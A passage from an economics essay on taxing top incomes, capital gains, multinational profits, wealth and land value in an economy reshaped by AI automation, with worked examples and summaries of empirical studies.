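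How sensible the 91 per cent rate was depends on how much of the response of top incomes to tax rates comes from changes in effort and how much from bargaining over pay. If it is all effort, 91 per cent was far above the rate that would have raised the most money. If it is mostly bargaining, rates of 80 to 90 per cent could have been about right.

### Would high rates slow innovation?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022) that the standard formula leaves out the most important drawback of a high top rate. Top earners in the paper include entrepreneurs whose ideas make everyone richer. If a founder works less, the whole economy may lose a better way of doing business that any number of people could have used at once, whereas a surgeon who works less deprives only patients of operations.

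Governments could subsidise ideas directly and tax the resulting incomes heavily, but Jones doubts that subsidies can reach most innovation. Walmart, for example, reported no spending on research and development in 2018, although its methods changed retailing. The prospect of a high income encourages such ideas, and a high tax weakens that incentive.

Suppose a government cuts the top rate from 75 to 50 per cent, which doubles the share that top earners keep. With an elasticity of effort of 0.2, entrepreneurs work 15 per cent harder (2 to the power of 0.2 is 1.15). In Jones's central case, 1 per cent more ideas raise output by 0.5 per cent, so output eventually rises by 7 per cent. About a tenth of national income is subject to the top rate, so the government loses revenue worth 2.5 per cent of national income. If everyone else bears that loss, it costs them 2.8 per cent of their income.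 This is less than their 7 per cent gain, so the tax cut leaves them better off.

The result depends heavily on how much ideas add to output:

| Rise in output from 1% more ideas | Top rate that raises the most revenue | Top rate that is best for workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 76% |
| 0.125% | 84% | 57% |
| 0.25% | 77% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 65% | 9% |
| 1% | 45% | −43% |

The two columns differ because a smaller economy lowers workers' wages as well as tax revenue. In the central case, where the elasticity of effort is 0.2, the best rate for workers is 9 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if the elasticity is 0.1 and falls to −26 per cent, a subsidy, if the elasticity is 0.3.

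Jones does not recommend a 9 per cent rate. He wants later studies to include the effect of ideas, and economists have not measured that effect precisely. Estimates of the total benefit from ideas, including basic research, imply that 1 per cent more research raises output by 0.25 to 2 per cent.

Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that inventors respond to tax. They linked patents to changes in state and federal tax rates over the twentieth century. When the share people kept after tax rose by 10 per cent, innovation in a state rose by more than 20 per cent. Part of the increase came from inventors moving in from other states, but individual inventors also produced 6 to 9 per cent more patents and citations.

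Economists have drawn opposite conclusions about top tax rates from the uncertain rewards of innovation. Alex Bell and colleagues compare becoming an inventor to buying a lottery ticket. They argue that a high top rate would lead few people to choose another career, because most inventors never reach the top bracket and those who do would still be rich after tax. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found that nearly three-quarters of founders of venture-backed companies received nothing when investors exited, while a few received more than a billion dollars. A cautious founder would value that gamble at only slightly more than zero, so Jones infers that a tax on the rare successes could discourage many attempts.

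The growth record neither confirms nor refutes Jones's case. Countries that cut top rates did not grow much faster than others, but an extra 7 per cent of output spread over 30 years is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect among everything else that affects growth.

### High top rates as insurance

A different kind of model supports rates close to 80 per cent even though it predicts substantial damage to the economy. Kindermann and Krueger (2022), in *High Marginal Tax Rates on the Top 1 Percent?*, simulate people who work, save and retire, and who don't know in advance how much they will earn. Each person has a small chance of earning extremely high pay, like a sports star or a successful founder, for a spell that usually lasts several years.

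In this model, a top marginal rate of 87 per cent raises the most revenue, and a rate of 79 per cent is best for people's well-being. At 79 per cent, the top 1 per cent cut their working hours by about a tenth, output immediately falls by 4 per cent, and total consumption is 6 per cent lower in the long run. But the loss falls on the few people who reach the top, while everyone earning up to about six times the median pays a lower average tax rate. People outside the top 1 per cent consume more at every age. The overall gain in well-being is equivalent to about 1.5 per cent more consumption for life.

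The tax works like insurance. People who do not yet know whether they will become stars would give up much of a star's income in return for lower taxes if they have an ordinary career. Stars keep working despite the tax because it leaves them with less money and they have not had time to build up a fortune.

The result depends on stardom being rare and temporary. Without these spells of high pay, the best rate falls below 40 per cent. If stars keep their status for life, taxing people already at the top at high rates causes a large overall loss, because they know they will never need the insurance. American data support the assumption that high earnings are temporary. In the 2000s, a worker in the top 0.1 per cent had a 57 per cent chance of still being there a year later. Kindermann and Krueger think their model suits sports and entertainment stars and some entrepreneurs, but not lawyers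 or doctors, who reach the top through long training.

A change in how people value consumption also lowers the best rate to 64 per cent. This is still far above Jones's 9 per cent, mainly because top earners' ideas raise everyone else's output in Jones's model, whereas Kindermann and Krueger's top earners are simply very productive at their own work.

### When top incomes come from owning capital

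Automation would probably concentrate income further, which would lower a. If a fell from 1.5 to 1.2, the average income above the threshold would be six times the threshold instead of three. With e still at 0.25, the revenue-maximising rate would rise from 73 to 77 per cent.

But e would probably rise, because owners of capital can choose when to sell their shares, and so when to pay tax on the gains. If most top income took this form and e reached 0.75, the best rate would be 1 ÷ (1 + 1.2 × 0.75), or 53 per cent. The 0.75 is only illustrative, though the Danish finding that capital income responds more strongly to tax than wages do supports using a higher e for capital income. If 0.5 of the 0.75 came from avoidance that the government could prevent by taxing all forms of income alike, e would fall to 0.25 and the best rate would return to 77 per cent.

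The tax would also matter far more to the government's budget. Dividing the top group's share of income by a gives the fraction of all income above the threshold. Today the top share is about 20 per cent, so 13 per cent of income is above the threshold, and a 73 per cent rate on it would raise just under 10 per cent of all income. Suppose that in a heavily automated economy the top 1 per cent reported 60 per cent of income and a was 1.2. Half of all income would then be above the threshold, and the tax would raise 38 per cent of income at a 77 per cent rate or 26 per cent at a 53 per cent rate. A high top rate can only supplement other taxes at today's concentration of income, but it could replace most of them in that economy.

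The formula needs only the spread of incomes and their response to tax, so it applies to dividends and profits as well as wages. The case for ignoring what the rich lose would also be stronger, since an extra dollar would mean even less to them compared with someone living on an income floor.

Capital responds to the tax over decades, whereas the studies above follow people for a few years. A short-run e would leave out machines that were never built because the tax reduced the reward for saving. It would also mix rent, which a government can tax without discouraging investment, with the normal return, which it cannot.

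Suppose half of top income were rent, with an elasticity of zero, and half were normal return, with a long-run elasticity of 1.5. The average elasticity would be 0.75 and the best single rate 53 per cent. If the government could tax the two separately, the same formula would give a rate close to 100 per cent on rent and 36 per cent on the normal return. A government that needed a high top rate would therefore gain a lot from being able to distinguish rent from normal return.

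The argument about working hours does not apply to owners who do no work. The bargaining argument applies only in a changed form. Few executives would be left to bargain over pay, but a company with a monopoly on an essential AI system would likewise take money from other people through its prices. A top rate on its owners' income would recover some of that money but would not lower the prices.

Jones's objection could become stronger and then weaker as automation advances. Under partial automation, a few people who direct AI research might produce ideas worth far more than before, so everyone else would lose a great deal if taxes discouraged them. Under full automation, AI would produce the ideas, and research would depend on investment in the hardware that runs it instead of on founders' effort. This again makes it important not to tax the normal return too heavily.

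The insurance argument would weaken for people already alive, because a fortune in shares can last for generations. Its owners would resemble Kindermann and Krueger's permanent stars and have no reason to want the insurance. But in the long run, the best top rate in their model is nearly the same whether stardom is temporary or permanent, because people not yet born do not know whether they will be rich. The argument therefore still supports high rates for future generations, perhaps including on inherited fortunes. However, the model's top rate applies only to earnings, and capital income is taxed separately.

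A top rate on capital income would also be harder to administer than one on wages. Bastani and Waldenström note that employers report each worker's wages, so governments can charge higher rates on higher pay. Taxes on capital income are usually proportional because it is hard to verify who the saver is and because people can move assets to whoever pays the lowest rate. For example, a parent facing a 77 per cent rate could give shares to four adult children who each faced 30 per cent. Bastani and Waldenström nevertheless conclude that if all income came from capital, redistributing capital income would be the only way to redistribute.

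## How owners of capital avoid taxes

Owners of capital can pay less than the official rate by giving shares to relatives, putting off sales, borrowing instead of selling, relabeling their income, booking profits in low-tax countries or moving to one. This already costs governments money, and it would cost far more if most income came from capital.

### Waiting to sell

Most countries tax a rise in an asset's price only when the owner sells. Economists call this delay deferral, and over a long period it is worth a great deal to the owner. For example, suppose an asset worth 100 grows 8 per cent a year and gains are taxed at 40 per cent. If the owner pays the tax every year, the asset grows 4.8 per cent a year after tax and is worth 408 after 30 years. If the owner pays only on sale, the asset grows to 1,006, and the owner pays 363 in tax and keeps 644. That is a return of 6.4 per cent a year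 after tax, 1.6 points less than the return before tax. The effective tax rate is therefore about 20 per cent, half the official rate.

| Years held | Final value with tax every year | Final value with tax on sale | Effective rate with tax on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 170 | 32% |
| 30 | 408 | 644 | 20% |
| 50 | 1,042 | 2,854 | 13% |

Owners who put off selling an asset benefit because the unpaid tax stays invested and keeps earning them a return, much like an interest-free loan from the government. If an owner dies without selling, American heirs can treat the asset as if they had bought it at its value on the day of death. Nobody then pays income tax on the gain made during the owner's lifetime, although the largest estates may owe estate tax.

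Deferring tax until sale also reduces the effect of high top rates. With a 77 per cent tax on sale, the effective rate after 30 years is about 52 per cent.

Owners can also switch from one asset to another without paying tax at the time. In Norway, companies pay no tax when they sell shares at a profit, so most wealthy Norwegians hold their shares through a company of their own (Blandhol 2025, *Curbing Tax Flight?*). The company can sell one investment and buy another, and the owner owes personal tax only on money taken out of the company.

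### Borrowing instead of selling

Owners who never sell their shares can borrow money to spend. Suppose a founder whose shares cost almost nothing wants 10 million dollars. The founder would have to sell 16.7 million dollars of shares to raise it, because 40 per cent of the proceeds would go in tax. Borrowing the 10 million against the shares incurs no tax, because a loan has to be repaid and so is not income.

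If interest is 5 per cent and the founder adds it to the debt, the debt reaches 43 million dollars after 30 years, while the 16.7 million dollars of unsold shares grows at 8 per cent to 168 million. If the founder then dies, the heirs can sell 43 million of shares without paying tax on the gain, repay the lender and keep about 125 million. Roughly 67 million of that comes from the tax the founder did not pay. The rest is the return from investing with borrowed money, which is risky because a lender can demand repayment if the share price falls.

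Borrowing against assets matters less for the very richest than is often assumed. An owner with 100 billion dollars who spends 10 million a year can easily cover that from dividends or a salary. A tax on these loans would affect owners who spend much more than their cash income, but most untaxed gains would remain untaxed.

### Giving income another name

Executives can swap salary for capital gains, and people who own their own company can pay themselves dividends instead of wages. Sweden, which taxes most capital income at 30 per cent, limits how much the owners of closely held firms can take at that rate. Norway sets its rates so that owners pay about the same tax either way. In 2022, a Norwegian company paid 22 in tax on 100 of profit, and its owner paid 35.2 per cent on a dividend of the remaining 78. The two taxes totalled 49.5 per cent of the profit, close to the top rate on wages.

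Relabelling wages as capital income would matter less in a heavily automated economy, where few people would earn wages. Owners would instead be tempted to pass off rent as normal return. If a government taxed rent at nearly 100 per cent and the normal return much more lightly, a company could buy computers from its sister company at twice their real price. Its investment would then look larger, and the tax authority would count more of its profit as normal return.

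Owners can avoid a wealth tax in similar ways, by manipulating the value or type of an asset. Sweden's wealth tax, which ended in 2007, exempted stakes of more than 25 per cent in private companies, so owners had a reason to move personal savings into their firms. Inspectors responded by counting a firm's cash as personal wealth when it exceeded twice the firm's short-term debts. Even so, the richest households paid an average of about 0.5 per cent, compared with the official rate of 1.5 per cent.

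Norway uses a company's accounts to value its unlisted shares, and in 2021 the resulting values were about 70 per cent of market value. Accounts leave out much of the value of software a company develops for itself, so the gap could be far wider for an AI company.

### Moving profits

A company can cut its tax bill by moving only the ownership of its software to a low-tax country. Suppose an AI company sells subscriptions worth 100 million euros in France and spends 20 million there on staff and offices. Its profit is 80 million, so it owes 20 million at the French rate of 25 per cent. But if a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent rate owns the software, it can charge the French business a licence fee of 75 million. The group then pays 1.25 million in France and 3.75 million in the other country, or 5 million in total.

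Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. Inspectors can check the price of steel this way, but when a company charges its subsidiary for an AI model that nobody else sells, they have no other price to compare the fee with.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that companies shift about 40 per cent of global profits offshore, costing governments 100 to 240 billion dollars a year. The 40 per cent makes more sense as a share of the profits multinationals earn outside their home countries than as a share of all profits. Global profits exceed 10 trillion dollars a year, so if companies shifted 40 per cent of them and saved only 10 cents in tax on each dollar, governments would lose more than 400 billion dollars a year.

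In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a remedy through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Groups with annual revenue above 750 million euros must pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. If a country charges less, it can collect the difference itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

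The United States withdrew from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a compromise from January 2026 exempts groups with an American parent from both of the rules that let other countries collect the difference when a group is taxed below the minimum. RSM, an accounting network, reported that only the United States qualified for this exemption at the time. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the exemption covers many of the firms that would matter most in a heavily automated economy.

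In return, countries kept the right to top up the tax on profits booked in their own territory, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. An American group with profits in Ireland still pays 15 per cent there. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects 5 billion euros from the tax next year and 3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls.

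The tax has therefore made profit shifting less rewarding but has returned little money to the countries where customers live. In the example, the group's total bill rises from 5 million to 12.5 million euros, but France still gets only 1.25 million. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether low-tax countries will now compete in other ways, such as offering tax incentives.

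### Moving abroad

Most countries tax people according to where they live, so a rich person can escape a tax by emigrating. The United States, however, taxes its citizens wherever they live. An American can easily move from California to Texas for lower taxes, but has to give up citizenship to escape federal tax.

Each Swiss canton sets its own wealth tax. In a 2022 paper, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth its residents declared rose by at least 43 per cent within six years. Tax records from two cantons suggest that about a quarter of the increase came from people moving in and a fifth from rising house prices. Brülhart and colleagues attribute much of the rest to evasion, since Swiss banks do not report customers' holdings to the tax authorities, which leaves people to decide what to declare. Moving between cantons is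 also much easier than emigrating, so the Swiss figure is a poor guide to how people would respond to a national wealth tax.

*Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) uses Swedish and Danish government records to study emigration. Sweden unexpectedly abolished its wealth tax after the 2006 election. The paper compares the richest households, who had paid the tax, with households not wealthy enough to owe it, before and after the change. Abolition made wealthy people 30 per cent less likely to leave. Because emigration was already rare, the long-run effect is small. Raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. Danish reforms in the 1980s and 1990s produced similar results.

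Many of those who emigrate are business owners. Employment at their firms fell by a third after they left, mostly because some firms closed. But other Swedish companies acquired 45 per cent of the firms that closed, and few workers suffered lasting losses. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that the emigration caused by a one-percentage-point rise in the tax lowers national employment by 0.02 per cent and output by 0.1 per cent.

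Of each extra dollar that the tax would raise if nobody reacted, the government loses 54 cents to changes in saving, avoidance and evasion and 22 cents to emigration, and keeps 24 cents. Emigration is the smaller loss, but it takes almost half of the 46 cents left after the other responses.

Wealthy residents of Norway became more likely to emigrate after the government raised taxes on them in 2022. The wealth tax rate on fortunes above 20 million kroner, about 2 million dollars, rose from 0.85 to 1.1 per cent, and the tax on dividends also rose. Blandhol compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with those worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group that emigrated each year rose from 0.2 per cent to more than 2 per cent. Those who left had paid 2.3 per cent of all wealth tax revenue the year before. About 40 per cent of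 them owned active firms, and revenue at those firms fell by 12.6 per cent compared with firms whose owners stayed.

In Blandhol's long-run model, the higher rates cut wealth tax revenue by more than 80 per cent, mainly because of emigration, and output by 1.3 per cent. That forecast is based on only one year of data after the reform. If 2 per cent of the richest households left every year, a fifth would be gone in just over a decade, but the loss would be far smaller if most of those who left in 2022 were bringing forward a move they already had in mind. Dividend tax rose at the same time, so the wealth tax was not the only reason to leave.

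The response appears to have been smaller in the United Kingdom. According to Blandhol, a 2025 paper by Arun Advani and colleagues found only a modest rise in emigration after Britain raised taxes on wealthy temporary residents. These residents already had ties abroad, so one might have expected them to leave readily.

All these studies describe economies where owners often run their companies in person, which gives them a reason to stay and means the business suffers if they leave. If AI systems managed the firms, an owner could leave without harming the business. Emigration would then reduce output less but might cost the government more tax revenue.

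### Billionaires on the ballot in California and France

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than a billion dollars. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise 100 billion dollars, which implies a tax base of 2 trillion. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban.

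Like a spending tax announced in advance, a one-time wealth tax that needs voters' approval gives people months to avoid it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, began cutting their ties with California before the vote on its proposed wealth tax, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay, and arranged with Meta to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. California depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents, so each departure would also have reduced its revenue every year afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the wealth tax but favours a national minimum tax, which would be much harder to escape by moving.

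Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Washington upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above a million dollars, Colorado adopted higher rates for higher incomes, and California extended an existing tax increase on incomes above 371,000 dollars. These taxes do little to stop owners from deferring tax, because an owner who does not sell assets reports little income.

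France has been debating a tax designed to address that problem. The economist Gabriel Zucman proposes that people with more than 100 million euros should pay at least 2 per cent of their wealth in tax each year. Someone worth 10 billion euros who already pays 20 million a year in other taxes would owe another 180 million.

France's National Assembly rejected versions of the Zucman tax in October 2026. *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (Boursorama, 2026) describes the debate as already turned towards the presidential election. In November, the Senate's right-wing and centrist majority again rejected a 2 per cent floor, according to *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman* (Jacquot, 2026).

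The most serious practical objection is that some owners are rich only on paper. A founder with a 10 per cent stake in an unprofitable AI company worth 10 billion euros would owe 20 million euros a year without receiving any dividends. The government could accept shares instead of cash, as in Altman's plan, but it would then gradually become a part-owner of the company.

### What governments could do about it

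Taxing gains every year would end deferral and remove most of the reason to borrow. This is straightforward for listed shares, but private companies have no daily market price. Owners might also have to sell shares to pay the tax, and they would expect a refund when prices fell. Without refunds, a 40 per cent tax would take 40 from someone whose shares rose from 100 to 200 and then fell back to 100.

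A government could avoid yearly valuations by taxing the gain at sale and charging interest on the delayed tax. In the 30-year example, the tax would have to be 598 instead of 363 to leave the owner with the same 408 as a yearly tax. This tax, 66 per cent of the gain, would give owners a strong incentive to put off selling and lobby for repeal.

Taxing gains at death is simpler, because somebody usually has to value an estate anyway. It ends the zero rate on gains held until death, but owners still benefit from delaying the tax, and the government collects the money late. A founder who is 45 today may live another 40 years, and wages could shrink long before then. Families might also have to sell a business to pay the tax.

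Exit taxes apply when a person emigrates. Some treat the owner as having sold all their assets on the day they leave. In Blandhol's model, a tax of 1 per cent of a firm's market value when its owner leaves noticeably reduces emigration, especially among the most productive entrepreneurs, and changes the wealth tax's effect on output from negative to positive. Sweden instead claims the right to tax gains for ten years after someone leaves, so people can avoid the tax by waiting longer than that to sell. Any exit tax may deter people from moving to a country or starting a company there. Announcing one in advance also gives people a reason to leave before it takes effect.

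Windfall Trust suggests raising the global minimum tax on companies from 15 to perhaps 25 per cent, which it roughly estimates would bring in at least 400 billion dollars a year. That estimate is optimistic as long as American groups remain exempt. Windfall Trust concedes that large companies might split themselves up if higher rates applied only to the most profitable firms.

A more direct answer to profit shifting is to tax companies where their customers are, because a company cannot move its customers to Bermuda the way it can move its software. Under a limited version of this in the OECD plan, countries would share the right to tax a quarter of a large company's profit above 10 per cent of its revenue, in proportion to the company's sales in each. If a company earned 40 billion dollars on revenue of 100 billion, countries would share a quarter of 30 billion, or 7.5 billion. A country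 with a tenth of the sales could tax 750 million of profit, compared with 4 billion if the whole profit were divided by sales.

American objections have stalled the plan, and countries have asked the OECD to propose how to continue, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The United States has an obvious reason to object, because the plan would move some of Google's tax payments to other countries. Google pays more than 80 per cent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. Governments could also reasonably disagree about where a sale to a business took place, for example when a German bank buys AI services and uses them for customers in ten countries.

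### Countries that import their AI

Most of these remedies assume that the owners live, or used to live, in the country that wants to tax them. Many countries will buy AI services from foreign companies. Suppose a British bank uses a foreign company's AI to replace staff who cost 100 million pounds a year. Taxes on labour average about 35 per cent of labour costs in OECD countries, so the government loses roughly 35 million. If the AI company charges 30 million, the bank's profit rises by 70 million and the government recovers 17.5 million through corporation tax at 25 per cent. If the AI company has no serious competitor and charges 90 million, the bank's profit rises by only 10 million and the government recovers 2.5 million.

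The other 90 million leaves the country as a fee. A British wealth tax or a higher top rate would not tax it, because the AI company's owners live abroad. The United States can tax both the company and its founders, so its problem is how to share income it can already tax. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, draws the same distinction and concludes from a simulation that an importing country can reach this income only by taxing it at its source. The foreign owners could also use the fees to buy the importing country's other assets.

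Britain could charge a percentage of the AI company's British revenue, or require the bank to withhold part of the fee. At 10 per cent, withholding would raise 9 million pounds in the example. Whether the AI company would raise its price to pass the tax on to British customers depends on its costs. If running the model costs almost nothing, the price that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it, so the company has no reason to change it. If electricity and chips make up much of the cost, customers would pay more of the tax.

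Politics may be the harder obstacle. Many tax treaties between rich countries forbid withholding taxes on licence fees, and the American threats over the minimum tax show how a country that hosts AI companies might respond to such a tax. A country that imports AI services therefore has good reason to rely partly on taxing things that cannot leave, such as its land and its residents' spending.

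## Land value taxation

Tax reformers have long been interested in taxing land, which cannot leave the country. A land value tax charges the owner a percentage of what a site would be worth without buildings, while an ordinary property tax charges a percentage of the value of the land and buildings together. Suppose a site is worth 200,000 dollars and the house on it is worth 300,000. A 1 per cent property tax and a 2.5 per cent land tax would both cost the owner 5,000 a year. If the owner adds an extension worth 100,000, the property tax rises to 6,000 but the land tax stays at 5,000. Neidle (2026) calculates in *What would a land value tax actually do?* that a property tax of 0.48 per cent a year is equivalent to an up-front tax of about 16 per cent on the value of home improvements.

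The best-known advocate of the land tax was Henry George, an American journalist who published *Progress and Poverty* in 1879. He had watched new railways in California make fortunes for people who owned land nearby. George argued that the surrounding community creates the value of a site, so the community should collect it. He wanted a single tax on land to replace all other taxes. Before George, Adam Smith had observed that land is in fixed supply and hard to hide, and David Ricardo had reasoned that landlords could not pass a tax on land rent to their tenants.

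### Why the owner cannot pass the tax on

Suppose a site without buildings rents for 10,000 dollars a year, and investors can earn 5 per cent elsewhere. The site is worth 200,000 dollars, because 5 per cent of that is 10,000. The government announces a permanent annual tax of 5 per cent of the site's market value. The owner cannot recover the tax by raising the rent, because the tenant already pays as much as anyone would offer and there are as many sites as before. Landlords can respond to a tax on buildings by building less until rents rise, but they cannot reduce the supply of land.

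The price adjusts instead. A buyer will pay a price P at which the rent covers both the 5 per cent return and the tax:

P = rent ÷ (interest rate + tax rate) = 10,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05) = 100,000

Before the tax, a buyer pays 200,000 dollars for a site and gives up 10,000 dollars a year in interest on that money. After the tax, the price falls to 100,000 dollars. The buyer then gives up 5,000 dollars a year in interest and pays 5,000 in tax, so owning the site still costs 10,000 a year. Economists call this fall in price capitalisation.

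| Tax rate on site value | Price of the site | Tax collected each year | Loss to the owner at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 166,667 | 1,667 | 33,333 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

The tax cannot collect more than the rent of 10,000. Quadrupling the rate from 5 to 20 per cent raises revenue by only 60 per cent, because the price of land falls as the rate rises. Altman's plan to tax private land at 2.5 per cent a year allowed for a 15 per cent fall in land prices. With a 5 per cent interest rate, the formula gives a fall of a third, so his plan would raise about a fifth less from land than he calculated.

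If prices adjust fully, the whole loss falls on whoever owns the land when the government announces the tax. Someone who bought a week earlier with borrowed money loses as much as someone whose family has owned an identical site for a century. Later buyers lose nothing, because the lower price compensates them for the tax. They would gain 100,000 dollars if the tax were repealed, so they have a reason to lobby for repeal. If the government announced the tax ten years before it began, the owner would lose about 61,000 dollars instead of 100,000.

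### What happened to house prices in Denmark

Danish municipalities have taxed land since the 1920s, at rates that used to differ widely between neighbouring towns. In 2007 the government merged 270 municipalities into 98, and each merged municipality had to set a single rate. The tax therefore rose in some places and fell in others for reasons largely unrelated to local house prices.

Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, studied 211,209 sales of single-family homes between 2001 and 2008. The tax rose in 139 areas, by an average of 0.34 per cent of land value, and fell in 105. In 2003, before the announcement, average prices in the two groups differed by 2,000 kroner. By 2007, homes in the areas with tax rises were 78,000 kroner, or about 5 per cent, cheaper. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a tax increase of 0.1 per cent of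 a home's total value lowered its price by about 4.3 per cent. This matches the formula if buyers discount future taxes at 2.3 per cent a year, which was close to Danish interest rates. They concluded that owners at the time of the announcement bore the whole tax.

Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and reached the opposite conclusion. They followed prices until 2019, compared sales of the same home before and after the change, and matched towns that had merged with each other. They also used the fact that the tax should affect homes more when land is a larger share of their value. The estimated effect on prices was almost exactly zero. Full capitalisation would fit their results only if buyers discounted future taxes at 8 per cent or more, well above most estimates of the rate for housing.

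Nielsson and colleagues reproduced the earlier result with a similar method, but it disappeared when they removed holiday homes and adjusted for how common these were in each area. Areas with many holiday homes had different tax changes, and their prices happened to diverge from those elsewhere at the time of the reform. The study by Nielsson and colleagues is more convincing because it compares each home with itself and covers 13 years after the change.

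The lack of a price change is harder to explain. Nielsson and colleagues suggest that Danish rent controls, which let landlords add tax increases to the rent, shifted the burden to tenants. But they have no direct evidence on rents, and they also found no effect on single-family homes, most of which are owner-occupied. Buyers may have overlooked the tax change, which was typically about 1,000 kroner (150 dollars) a year on an average home. Buyers would probably notice a tax that took half the site's rental value.

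Studies of ordinary property taxes do not settle the matter. *House Price Responses to a National Property Tax Reform* (Elinder and Persson, 2017) used more than 100,000 Swedish sales and found that prices responded only for the most expensive homes. *Welfare Effects of Property Taxation* (Löffler and Siegloch, 2024) examined 5,500 municipal tax changes in Germany and found that landlords passed 83 per cent of the burden on to tenants. The German tax covered buildings as well as land, so the result is weak evidence about a tax on land alone.

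If a land tax does not lower land prices, future buyers share the burden with today's owners. No one then faces as large a sudden loss, but the tax also takes less from people already rich in land.

### Does the tax lead to more building?

Supporters often say that a land tax encourages owners to build on empty sites. The best-known test is in Pennsylvania, where cities may tax land at a higher rate than buildings. In 1979 and 1980, Pittsburgh raised its rate on land to more than five times its rate on buildings. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that the value of new building permits was about 70 per cent higher in the 1980s than in the previous two decades, while the average for 15 comparable cities fell. They attributed most of the boom to a shortage of office space, but thought the land tax helped by letting the city avoid raising other taxes that would have discouraged building.

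Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman compared Pennsylvania cities that taxed land at a higher rate than buildings and found more construction where the gap between the rates was larger. Pittsburgh went back to a single rate in 2001, after a reassessment sharply raised the assessed value of many homeowners' land.

In Denmark, Nielsson and colleagues found that higher land taxes had no effect on the amount of housing or on the development of empty plots. This is compatible with the American results. American cities with separate rates for land and buildings taxed buildings less than they would have with a single rate, which made building more profitable. Denmark changed only the tax on land, which does not affect the profit from adding a building. The gain in construction therefore comes from cutting the tax that the land tax replaces.

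Other evidence is thin. Goodwin-Hawkins (2026), in *A Land Value Tax for Wales?*, reviewed 70 studies and found that most claims for the tax were plausible but had little direct support. In the Australian state of Victoria, construction rose by about 20 per cent in the short term, but the sample was small. In Taipei, more than 80 per cent of the development plots the city had auctioned stayed idle despite a land tax. The tax seems to encourage building mainly where demand is already strong and planners allow it.

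Simulations produce much larger benefits. *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, a Centre for Economic Policy Research paper by Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues (2021), models an American tax on land value that rises from 0.55 to 5.55 per cent over 20 years. In the simulation, the government uses the revenue to cut tax rates on income from capital by 28 percentage points and on income from work by 10.

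| Reform in the model | Rise in output | Gain in well-being, as % of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Land tax of 5.55%, lower income taxes | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| Wealth tax on land and capital that raises the same amount | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| Land tax of 20%, consumption tax of 12.2%, no income taxes | About 26% | 5.2% |

In a version with separate workers, capitalists and landlords, the average gain in well-being from the first reform rises to 6.4 per cent, though that average could include large losses for landlords. Goodwin-Hawkins also warns that models of this kind often assume a land tax causes no distortions, so they cannot test whether it does.

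The gains in the model, like Pittsburgh's boom, come from cuts to other taxes, which limits how well the model applies to a heavily automated economy. A large cut in capital taxes would benefit the people who own the machines and use up revenue that could have supported people without wages. If the government paid out the land revenue as cash instead, output would rise much less.

### Separating the land from the building

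A land tax requires a value for the land alone, but most city sites have a building on them. Assessors have three main ways to estimate the land's value: use sales of nearby empty plots, subtract the depreciated cost of the building from the price of the whole property, or use statistics on many sales to estimate how much each feature of a location adds to the price.

Neidle reports that the Welsh government published parallel tests of several valuation methods in March 2026. The methods identified broadly the same places as having valuable land but produced different values for it, and none was accurate enough for a working tax. Denmark suspended its valuations in 2013, after auditors found that three-quarters of house valuations bore no relation to market prices. The replacement system is still incomplete, years after its deadline.

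Other governments do better by revaluing every year. New South Wales values 2.7 million plots annually. Doucet notes in *Does Georgism Work, Part 3* that British Columbia revalues all its property each year with a staff of about 690, and that owners who appeal usually dispute the value of the building, since neighbours can easily compare their land. Neidle argues that land may even be easier to value than whole properties, because an official at a desk can see a site's location but not the inside of the building.

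Accurate assessments matter more as the tax rate rises. Doucet suggests collecting at most 85 per cent of the rent. If the assessor overvalued a site by 15 per cent, the tax would take almost 98 per cent of the true rent. If the assessor overvalued it by 20 per cent, the tax would take 102 per cent, and the owner would do better to abandon the site. At the low rates that governments charge now, the same error would cost the owner little.

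### Owners with valuable land and little income

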